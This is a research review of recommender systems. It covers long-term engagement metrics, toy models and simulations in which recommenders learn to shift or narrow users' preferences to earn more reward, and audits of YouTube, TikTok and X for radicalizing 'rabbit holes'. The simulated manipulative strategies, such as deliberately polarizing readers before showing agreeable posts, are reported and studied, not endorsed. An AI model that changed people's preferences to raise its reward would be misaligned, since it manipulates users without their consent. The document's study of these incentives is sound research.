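Papers in this field often describe their goal as user satisfaction, but most measure usage. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) defines long-term satisfaction as the sum of a simulated user's rewards, such as clicks or ratings, over a session. Chen and colleagues took it as a sign of greater enjoyment when YouTube's first correction led people to watch more videos without spending more time. They also counted it as a better experience when the top-K correction led people to spend more time on slightly fewer videos.

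Return visits are a better measure than clicks in one respect, because a misleading thumbnail can attract clicks but won't bring many people back the next week. Returning to a saved Pin is even more deliberate. But a reward for return visits misses the benefit to someone who learns a good exercise for back pain and never needs to look at it again. Pinterest's results suggest that this affects what people find. With the revisitation model, saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell for finance, health and quotes.

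EASQ is the only one of these systems that rewards something other than behavior. Its results are encouraging, but they don't show which goal Kuaishou would put first, because satisfaction and watch time rose together. Kuaishou would have to choose if a version of the feed left people more satisfied but less inclined to keep watching. Facebook faced a similar choice with its "bad for the world" model and chose the version that reduced visits less.

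## Whether optimization rewards changing people's preferences

A recommender trained on what people do later can get its reward by learning what they like and showing them more of it. It could also do so by changing what they like, so that they become easier to satisfy. The fifth premise in the argument for concern is that optimization over long horizons can reward such changes.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

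A recommender influences someone if they think, want or do something different from what they would have without it. One kind of influence is a preference shift, a change in what a person likes or wants caused by what the recommender showed them. Influence often happens without a preference shift, as when a feed leads a lifelong chess player to a new chess channel. That player's click record may look just like that of someone who came to like chess because of the feed.

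Persuasion changes people by giving them reasons or information that they can examine and reject. Manipulation is harder to define. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes it as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission and in a way that reduces their autonomy. Some philosophers add that the target must not know about it. Ashton and Franklin disagree, because people can understand exactly how something is influencing them and still give in to it.

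"Deliberate" is an awkward word for software, and *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a definition that avoids it. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This applies the mouse-and-cheese test to a recommender's training. If we combine the two ideas, a recommender manipulates someone when its training favors a recommendation because of how it changes them, and they would not agree to the change.

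A feed can persuade someone to love opera by showing them a conductor explaining how an aria is built. It can also change the same preference without giving any reason, by playing the same arias until they sound familiar. Most people come to like music in both ways at once, so the two are hard to separate. Few would call either one manipulation, even if the platform's training favored opera because opera lovers return more often.

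Suppose a feed narrows a user's interests to a single video game because narrow interests are easier to serve. None of the videos deceives the user, and they enjoy each one. They would probably have said no if asked beforehand whether they wanted to lose interest in cooking, football and travel, but a year later they may not miss any of these. Whether the feed manipulated them depends on whether we judge it by their earlier preferences or their later ones.

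### A model with two kinds of user

A simple example with invented numbers reproduces the incentive to narrow people's interests. A user with broad tastes engages at a rate of 0.5 per step, and a user with narrow tastes at 0.8. Showing narrow content to a user with broad tastes lowers the rate to 0.3 but has a 50% chance of permanently narrowing their tastes. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the recommender always gives a broad user what they like, the discounted return is

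0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.0

A user who is already narrow is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.0. Let V be the value of showing a broad user narrow content until they convert. Each attempt earns 0.3, after which the user is equally likely to be narrow (worth 8.0) or still broad (worth V):

V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8.0 + 0.5 × V)

V = 3.9 / 0.55 ≈ 7.1

Converting the user therefore yields about 40% more reward than leaving their preferences unchanged. No one programmed the system to convert users, and its reward counts only engagement. It can learn to convert them without representing their tastes, as long as the learning algorithm detects that a dull stretch of narrow content tends to come before a long run of high engagement.

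A recommender that considers only the next step would leave the user alone, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. For one that looks further ahead, each narrow post costs 0.2 now and has some chance of adding 0.3 to every later step. Converting pays when

chance of conversion × 0.3 × γ / (1 − γ) > 0.2

If a post has a 50% chance of converting each person who sees it, the discount factor γ has to exceed about 0.57, a horizon of just over two steps. Pinterest's RecoMind and Kuaishou's return-time policy both have longer horizons. But no real post converts half the people who see it. If the chance were one in 1,000, γ would have to exceed 0.9985, a horizon of about 670 steps.

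Whether the change is permanent matters less. If half of all narrow users went back to broad tastes at each step, converting users to narrow tastes would still yield more discounted reward at a discount factor of 0.9, though only slightly (5.25 versus 5.0).

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about a person whose preferences can change once, permanently. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, optimizing over a long enough horizon always rewards causing the change. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. The total is zero over two steps, and optimization favors converting Bob when the horizon is three steps or longer.

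They also point out that the numbers don't show whether a change is good. If we rename the broad user "someone who has never tried opera" and the narrow user "an opera lover", the recommender will make the same choice for the same reason.

### What happened to simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn such a strategy. In each session, their program recommended 30 political posts to a simulated reader, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Its reward was the number of clicks. A "strong left" reader initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The simulation included a backlash effect, loosely modeled on polarization research, in which each post from the opposing side made readers more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The program's only data were how often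 it had recommended each source and how often the reader had clicked.

The program learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the reader was on, the next quarter showing mostly posts from the opposing side, and the second half showing posts the reader agreed with. Showing the strong-left reader eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If those posts raise the reader's click rate to 75%, the last 15 posts produce 5.25 extra clicks. The program did not use the strategy on centrists, since the backlash did not affect them. It did use the strategy on partisan readers it had not encountered in training.

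A much cruder program earned about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a safer one would have done nearly as well. The comparison is imperfect because some of the random posts came from the opposing side and polarized readers a little. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extended the idea to programs with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr did not try to prove that anyone is doing this or that current technology would allow it.

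*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences are represented as directions on a circle. These users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect the feed to offer. In some parts of the circle they choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The table gives average totals per user. The last two columns show how well the items users chose match their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, respectively.

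| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by starting preferences | Scored by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by recommending items that were worthless by the users' original standards. The penalized version, which was also rewarded for the scores in the last two columns, largely avoided this but got 30% less engagement than the long-term recommender. If a real platform lost even a hundredth as much engagement, the loss would cancel out most of the gains companies have reported from training for long-term value.

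Carroll and colleagues want companies to estimate preference shifts before deploying a recommender. The researchers trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose, then used it to predict how those users' preferences would change under a recommender they had never used. The manipulative recommender's estimated combined score was too high, at 8.91 compared with a true score of 6.33, but it still ranked well below the penalized version. With real users, nobody could check the estimates directly, because logs don't record preferences. The method also requires an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices.

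Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, worked mostly with equations. They describe people and items by lists of numbers, as X's retrieval stage does. After seeing an item, a person moves toward it in proportion to how much they already liked it, or away from it if they disliked it:

new preference ∝ *p* + η (*p* · *q*) *q*

Here *p* is the person, *q* is the item, *p* · *q* is how much the person likes it (from −1 to 1), and η is how easily their preferences change. With η = 0.1, someone who starts out liking an item at 0.2 will like it at 0.47 after ten showings and 0.81 after twenty. Maximizing ratings is then almost trivial, because the recommender only has to find something the person mildly likes and keep showing it.

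Dean and Morgenstern's equation leaves out boredom, although they cite evidence that real people would get bored. They also designed a recommender that aims instead to keep people's preferences where they started. It mixes items that pull preferences in different directions so that the effects roughly cancel. This requires a varied enough catalog and some knowledge of the person's initial tastes.

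The average tastes of a platform's users can also change without any individual's tastes changing. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, readers who liked the top article became more likely to return, and those who didn't became less likely. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. A recommender can improve its metrics by driving away users who are hard to serve, and a researcher comparing average tastes before and after could easily mistake this for a change in individual preferences.

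### Tests on real people

No published experiment appears to have shown a deployed recommender changing people's tastes because doing so increased engagement. Several studies of real people test parts of this idea.

Recommendations can change tastes when someone designs them to. Porcaro and Gómez (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, sent 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most had not known or liked the genre much. Diverse recommendations made them more open to it and weakened some of their preconceptions, both good and bad. This is close to the opera case, except that the recommendations were designed for a study rather than to increase engagement on a platform.

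Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied the effect of turning off personalization on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, 2 million randomly chosen users saw random posts while 6 million kept their usual feed. The random feed reduced views of "toxic" posts, which attacked India's Muslim minority, by 27% and time on the platform by 35%. Users with the random feed were 18% more likely than before to share the toxic posts they did see. Kalra estimates that reducing exposure to such posts by 1% reduces sharing by only 0.16%, and concludes that behavior depends mostly on tastes people already have.

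The experiment is good evidence that people's tastes don't change quickly when their feeds do, but weaker evidence of where those tastes came from. In the two-state model, conversion is permanent, so a user converted by the old algorithm would keep seeking out the same posts after the company switched it off, just like someone who had always wanted them. A better test would randomize people's feeds from the day they join.

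*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities told viewers in short clips to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each person's feed had included one. Late-night use rose instead, by 14.75%, and total use rose 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

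Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed existing preferences rather than changing them. In their explanation, the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they enjoyed it. Once these users responded to the clips, it recommended more celebrity videos. The size of the effect fits this account. The campaign raised the share of people who received a clip by only about 16 percentage points. If the 2.18% increase is an average over the whole treatment group, the additional recipients must have increased their use by about 13% of average use. That is a large effect for one clip of under thirty seconds, but it is less surprising if the clip changed what the feed showed them afterwards.

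By then, though, weeks of extra celebrity videos may have made people fonder of celebrities. The platform could have distinguished the two explanations by showing the clips to another group without letting the recommender learn from their responses. If that group had also started using the platform more, the clips would have changed the people rather than the recommender.

### How far the incentive reaches

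Like Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, all these simulations assume the effects they find, so they can't show how easily real people change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive.

Researchers can simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users browsed a film service that offered only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower. But the language model may just be reproducing what people have written about the effects of repeated exposure, and the developers want further validation.

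Real tastes may also change too slowly, and for too many other reasons, for an algorithm to learn how to change them. Slowness alone doesn't rule out such learning. On the platform in Luo and colleagues' study, a typical user watches at least five seconds of about 120 videos a day. At that rate, the 670 steps needed when one post in 1,000 converts someone would take less than six days. That is not much longer than the time horizon of Kuaishou's return-time policy, which is roughly four days for a frequent user.

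Noise is the greater obstacle, as it is when companies train for return visits. Platforms can average over millions of people, which helps them learn what usually happens to a certain kind of user after a certain kind of video. Averaging helps less if the same video affects people differently.

A recommender can also shift preferences without any incentive to do so. Suppose narrow content got 0.6 from a broad user instead of 0.3. A system that optimized only for the next click would then show it to everyone, and after five steps 97% of broad users would have become narrow. The system would show the same content even if nobody's tastes could change, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition it is not exploiting user tampering. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, but less strongly.

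Optimizing over a longer horizon sometimes even helps, because clickbait earns a click now but makes people trust the feed less later. Showing it is therefore rewarded less when a system optimizes for long-term engagement than when it optimizes for immediate clicks. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Keeping horizons short would remove some incentives to change people but strengthen others.

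All media, including radio stations, change people's tastes, and so do schools and friends. Dean and Morgenstern cite models in which a population polarizes even though everyone sees the same content. A preference shift therefore can't count as a harm in itself. A record label that promotes whichever genre is cheapest to produce also has an incentive to change what people like, although recommenders can act on that incentive separately for each person.

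The fifth premise is true as a claim about incentives. Optimizing over a long horizon can reward a recommender for changing people's preferences, and training can produce a recommender that does so. It is unknown whether any deployed recommender has learned to do this. Slow changes in taste are less likely to have been learned than quick ones, such as getting someone absorbed in a topic for an evening.

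### Why "unwanted" needs a baseline

In the two-state model, engagement rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when a user becomes narrow, so the change would look like an improvement if judged by engagement data alone. To call it unwanted, someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise and whose preferences to use in judging the result.

The natural comparison is with life without the recommender, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper uses a random feed as an approximation, but Kalra's experiment shows that a random feed is far from neutral. People given one spent a third less time on the platform, and those who had previously seen the least toxic content saw about three more toxic posts in the month than the ten or so they would otherwise have seen. A random feed also depends on what other people happen to upload. Companies use the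 previous version of the recommender as the baseline in A/B tests, but if both versions narrow people's interests equally, the test will show no difference.

Deciding who should judge is no easier. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight standards and finds a flaw in each:

| Standard for judging what the AI does | Why it is appealing | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences at the start | New preferences can't justify themselves | It blocks growth, including a new love of opera |
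| Their preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any change passes if the person ends up content |
| Their preferences at each moment | The person living through it is the judge | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Only the immediate response | The system ignores its effect on the future | It still rewards clickbait |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI | It allows natural change | It gives the AI no credit for improving on natural change |
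| Each moment's preferences, with no influence allowed | It rules out manipulation | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| One "correct" set of preferences | It can exclude known mistakes | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person must be at least as well off | No version of the person loses | Often only doing nothing passes |

Training a recommender to maximize total engagement comes closest to judging by the preferences a person has at each moment, because each click reflects their preferences at the time. Under that standard, converting the broad user is the right choice. Judging by starting preferences would protect the broad user, but it would also keep a narrow user narrow even if they later wanted to try something new.

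An AI that optimizes for a person's starting preferences can even make that person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to hate, and keeps him there because his earlier self wanted it.

Ashton and Franklin think these problems can't be solved without asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't might welcome a feed that weakened their taste for such films, and someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them might welcome one that helped them do so. Comparison with a random feed would flag both changes as suspicious. By the standard of meta-preferences, the opera lover's feed is acceptable if they wanted to broaden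 their tastes, while the narrowing feed is a problem if the user wanted to keep theirs.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Nobody would answer that question for each of the 400 or so videos a feed may show in a day, so people would have to give general instructions, such as "help me get into classical music." These instructions express meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Meta-preferences change more slowly than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might learn to change them too. A feed could lead someone to admire single-minded devotion to a game, and that person would then give it permission to narrow their interests.

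## Audits of YouTube and the rabbit-hole hypothesis

The best-known claim that a recommender changes people is about politics on YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube promotes increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026). Russell made a similar claim about recommenders in general in testimony to the US Senate.

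The rabbit-hole hypothesis is the claim that recommendations lead people step by step to more extreme content than they would have chosen. It has three parts:

- As someone follows recommendations, the next ones become more extreme.
- The person therefore watches more extreme content than they would have watched without the recommender.
- Enough people follow recommendations in this way for the effect to matter outside a test.

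YouTube could check all three by giving a random group of new users only search and subscriptions, while everyone else got the usual recommendations. If people with recommendations watched more extreme videos than those without, and the gap widened over months, that would confirm the hypothesis. Finding that YouTube recommends far-right videos to people who already watch them wouldn't be enough, since they may just want more. People's viewing can also change without their opinions changing. Researchers have tested effects on opinion separately in experiments on people, some of them using YouTube-like sites.

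### Why panels and ordinary sock puppets fall short

Researchers outside YouTube have mostly used two other methods. In a panel study, volunteers let a company record which pages they visit. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run their own accounts or browser sessions and record what the platform recommends. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, explain why neither method can separate the algorithm's influence from the user's.

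A panel shows what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. Someone who watched ten far-right videos may have found all ten at the top of the page, or may have searched for them while YouTube recommended cooking videos. Panel studies have found that, on average, people do not watch more radical content over time or as a session goes on, and that those who watch radical content on YouTube tend to seek it out on other sites too. This suggests that the demand comes from users, but a panel can't show what they would have watched without recommendations.

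A sock puppet has the opposite problem. It records every recommendation but has no preferences. A puppet that always accepts recommendations may end up watching partisan videos, but the recommender has added nothing if an otherwise identical person who ignored all recommendations would have watched equally partisan videos. Researchers also have to choose the puppet's viewing history in advance, and a history made up entirely of extreme videos may not resemble any real viewer's.

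### Four bots with the same history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods. A counterfactual bot is a sock puppet that copies a real person's viewing history and then follows a fixed rule, while another bot keeps copying the person. The study had five steps:

1. The researchers began with a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. They took 24,871 histories, each of 120 consecutive YouTube videos, from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140.
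2. They gave each video the political score of its channel. Scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and higher scores are further right. "Far right" means at least two standard deviations above zero.
3. They chose 125 histories, which they call focal users. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right content. Such far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.
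4. For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four.
5. For the next 60 videos, the control bot went on copying the person. Another bot always took the "up next" video, a third picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

YouTube does not always respond to the same history in the same way, so the researchers repeated the experiment up to three times per focal user. This produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each. They then calculated

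preference = score of the control bot's videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

If the control bot averaged 0.15 and the up-next bot 0.06, the preference would be 0.09. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute that difference to the person, because YouTube's suggestions led to less partisan videos. For a far-right viewer, a rabbit hole would make the preference negative, since the recommendations would be further right than the person's own choices.

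The results were positive for all three rules:

| Rule | Preference | In standard deviations | Change per far-right video in the history | Change per further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 | +0.003 | 0.000 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 | +0.003 | 0.000 |
| Random from homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 | +0.002 | 0.000 |

Following recommendations therefore led to less partisan viewing on average. The difference was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right content. Twenty extra far-right videos in a viewing history added about 0.06 to the up-next figure, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap would have shrunk over the 60 steps if the recommendations were gradually becoming more extreme, but it did not. An additional experiment with far-left viewers had similar results. However, individual runs varied widely, and the regression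 behind the table explains only 3% to 7% of the variation.

The researchers also tested whether YouTube overreacts to a brief burst of interest in far-right videos. People went on to watch more far-right content after such a burst, but YouTube's recommendations did not lead the rule-following bots to watch as much. This gap widened as the number of far-right videos among the last six in the history shared by person and bots rose from two to four.

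A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots copied a far-right viewer for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to copying a centrist. After roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like the one a centrist would see, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still included a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. In Reissman and Gardiner's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi attributes this difference to the sidebar depending more on the current video and the homepage more on the user's preferences. The sidebar's quick change may therefore be weak evidence of how long YouTube retains information about someone's interests.

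### The audit that found bias along the trail

Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) reached a more worrying conclusion in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*. They ran 100,000 sock puppets. Each puppet watched 100 videos of one ideology for 30 seconds apiece, then started from a random political video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

They scored individual videos rather than channels, using the people who shared each video on Twitter:

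slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

Here R and L are the numbers of well-known right-wing and left-wing accounts that those people follow. If they follow 90 on the right and 10 on the left, the slant is 0.8.

By the twentieth recommendation, the share of right-wing videos shown to right-wing sock puppets had grown to 1.37 times its starting level, and the share of left-wing videos shown to left-wing ones had grown to 1.32 times. The starting videos were split evenly among five ideological categories, so the right-wing share rose from 20% to about 27%. The average slant of the right-wing videos also rose, from 0.78 to 0.83. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube directs users, especially those on the right, to "increasingly radical content".

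Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues were more cautious in the version they published in December 2023, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, which reports no meaningful increase in extremity. The average slant of very right-wing videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. For very right-wing puppets, the share of such videos jumped to 1.7 times its starting level at the first recommendation, then fell to 1.37 times by the twentieth. Ordinary personalization would produce a jump at the first step when the starting video is random, whereas a rabbit hole should produce a steady climb.

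Their best evidence for a rabbit hole concerns channels that other researchers had listed as problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, although the puppets had not watched any of them in training. The share then fell, perhaps because the lists cover fewer of the channels that appear late in a trail. About 36% of puppets came across at least one listed channel. The lists are broad and include socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon and white-identity channels. Very right-wing puppets saw the most listed channels, which made up 1.4% of their recommendations over whole trails, compared with 1.0% for centrist puppets. The increase along the trail was also largest for the very right-wing group.

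Much of the disagreement between the two teams comes from what they compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer chooses far-right videos 60% of the time. Far-right videos make up 30% of YouTube's recommendations to a bot with this viewer's history, and 5% to a bot with a centrist's history. Haroon and colleagues would compare 30% with 5% and correctly find bias toward the viewer's politics, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare 30% with 60% and correctly find moderation.

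The bots also gave YouTube different viewing histories. Haroon's puppets were logged out and watched only political videos of one kind, a hundred in a row, while the counterfactual bots were logged in and copied ordinary people's mixed viewing. Only about half of the histories Hosseinmardi's team chose from included even one minute of news, so the puppets gave YouTube a much stronger partisan signal than most real users do.

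### What the "preference" figure includes

The subtraction compares a person with a rule, but it does not compare the same person with and without a recommender. The people in the panel were using YouTube normally, so they often chose from its recommendations, and the control bots copied those choices. If YouTube had drawn someone toward far-right videos in 2018, that person would have shown a strong "preference" for them in 2022.

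A watch history also records only responses to what the system offered, and Luo and colleagues use this limitation to explain their celebrity-clip result. Some of what looks like taste in a 120-video history may therefore reflect what YouTube happened to recommend earlier.

The rule-following bots also don't choose videos the way people do. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video 10% of the time, while a person who always looks for them will watch nothing else. The subtraction attributes the whole difference to the person, even though the recommender supplied every far-right video they watched. The test can therefore miss a recommender that adds a few extreme videos to each page for the people most likely to pick them.

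Such people might have found the videos without recommendations. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022) emphasizes two other routes, channel subscriptions and links from other sites. This is evidence against the rabbit-hole hypothesis, though some people may have first discovered a channel through a recommendation and subscribed later.

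Scoring by channel is a smaller problem. It misses any shift from a channel's moderate videos to its extreme ones, and about 20% of the videos had no score. Haroon and colleagues found that videos from a single outlet, such as CNN, vary widely in slant. But their scores for individual videos barely became more extreme along a trail, so scoring by channel probably doesn't miss a large effect.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said the change cut watch time on "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. The counterfactual bots ran in early 2023, so their results can't refute what Tufekci wrote about the YouTube of 2018, and nobody outside the company can recreate the 2018 system. If the change was as large as YouTube said, the amount of extreme content people watch depends heavily on decisions the company could reverse.

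Averages can also hide a rare effect. The researchers chose the histories heavy in far-right content from a pool supplied by only 90 people. If recommendations radicalized one user in 1,000, an experiment with 125 histories would almost certainly miss it, yet the same rate would amount to 2.6 million people on a platform with 2.6 billion users. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* is a useful alternative because it studies people who did become more extreme, although their histories alone can't show what caused the change.

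None of these objections is evidence for a rabbit hole. Two very different audits found little or no escalation on YouTube after 2019, which makes a strong effect on typical users unlikely. Researchers still don't know to what extent earlier recommendations contributed to the tastes of the heaviest far-right viewers.

### YouTube Shorts and TikTok

Recommendations on YouTube Shorts, the company's feed of short vertical videos, tend to move away from politics. Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, started from 4,542 videos, about half of which concerned the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's 2024 election. They scrolled through 50 recommendations from each, watching every video for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute, and collected 685,842 videos in all. Even the first recommendations had almost nothing to do with the original political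 topic, and entertainment soon dominated. Watching for longer made no difference.

These sessions had no login, cookies or history, so YouTube had almost no data about the viewer. The result shows what Shorts recommends to a new viewer, and a regular viewer of political videos might get a very different feed. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) compared still images from the videos instead of their text. Recommendations that started from South China Sea videos were more varied than those that started from general content, but this audit's sessions also had no history.

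Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested personalization in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They ran 68 accounts, most of them for about an hour a day over 15 days. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's assigned interests. The accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

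Some accounts began with 25 videos on one contested topic, and later also responded to any cooking videos that TikTok showed them. With eight accounts per topic, the totals over the 15 days were very different:

| Topic | Videos on the topic that TikTok recommended |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

On TikTok, cooking videos took over the feeds of accounts focused on climate change, vaccines or a flat earth, while politics continued to fill 60% to 80% of the feeds of accounts focused on US politics. Accounts that began with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of two videos about vaccines in 15 days, the opposite of what the rabbit-hole hypothesis predicts. Popularity can't easily explain this difference between topics, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are both very popular. TikTok may be limiting topics that attract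 misinformation, but outside auditors can't confirm this.

The accounts interested in politics mostly kept seeing videos from the side they had started with, and the balance between left and right did not shift over time. This test wouldn't detect a rabbit hole within one side, because Pecher and colleagues recorded whether a video was left- or right-wing but not how extreme it was.

### Language-model agents on X

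The most troubling recent results come from X. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts there from November 5 to 28, 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas based on census data and political surveys. GPT-4o read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every day, each account spent four sessions on the default For You feed and four on Following, which the researchers used as the chronological comparison. They measured

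amplification = (share of posts in For You ÷ share of posts in Following − 1) × 100%

An asterisk in the table marks a result that is statistically indistinguishable from zero:

| Type of post | Share in Following | Share in For You | Amplification | For left-leaning agents | For right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
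| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

For You showed about 4.5 more polarizing posts and 1.5 more toxic ones per 100 posts. It amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups, so matching posts to each user's politics can't fully explain this. The entire increase in toxic posts was in left-leaning agents' feeds. One possible reason is that X counts hostile reactions, such as arguing under a politician's post, as engagement, but Morosini and colleagues did not test this.

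The comparison has its own complications. For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the two feeds differ in what they can show as well as in how they order it. The agents had chosen whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions, so X influenced the baseline too. They were also encouraged to respond to at least one post in five, whereas people on most platforms engage with fewer than one in 100. X therefore received far more feedback than a real user would have given.

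Other audits suggest the pattern extended beyond one election. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), sock puppets followed seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties, and the default feed showed them more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Bandy and Diakopoulos found in 2021, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, that its algorithmic feed showed more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources.

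### What differs between platforms

| Audit | What the researchers compared recommendations with | Main result | Did content become more extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues | What real viewers watched next | Less partisan viewing | No |
| YouTube, Haroon and colleagues | Other puppets and the start of the trail | Recommendations matched the puppet's politics | Very slightly |
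| YouTube Shorts, Cakmak and colleagues | The starting video | Entertainment replaced politics | Not measured |
| TikTok, Pecher and colleagues | Cooking videos and earlier days | Politics stayed, other contested topics faded | Not measured |
| X, Morosini and colleagues | The Following feed | More toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts | Not measured over time |

YouTube's sidebar recommends videos based on the one on the screen, and most videos aren't about politics. X's algorithm had far more political material to draw on, since 38% of the posts in the agents' Following feeds were political even before the algorithm added more. A small preference for posts that provoke a reaction will therefore have more visible political effects on X than on a site where people mostly watch music and cooking videos.

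Company policy probably also matters. YouTube deliberately reduced borderline content in 2019, and a similar decision may explain why vaccine videos disappeared on TikTok. All three companies optimize for engagement, so that goal alone doesn't determine how much extreme content a recommender shows.

The audits agree much less about which side the platforms favor. Haroon and colleagues trained some puppets on equal amounts of very left-wing and very right-wing video, and YouTube gave them homepages that leaned heavily right. But *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports an audit in which YouTube moved users away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. Yasir Zaki, who worked on that audit, later helped find the opposite skew on TikTok. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential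 race* (Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that accounts that began with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their side than those that began with Democratic videos.

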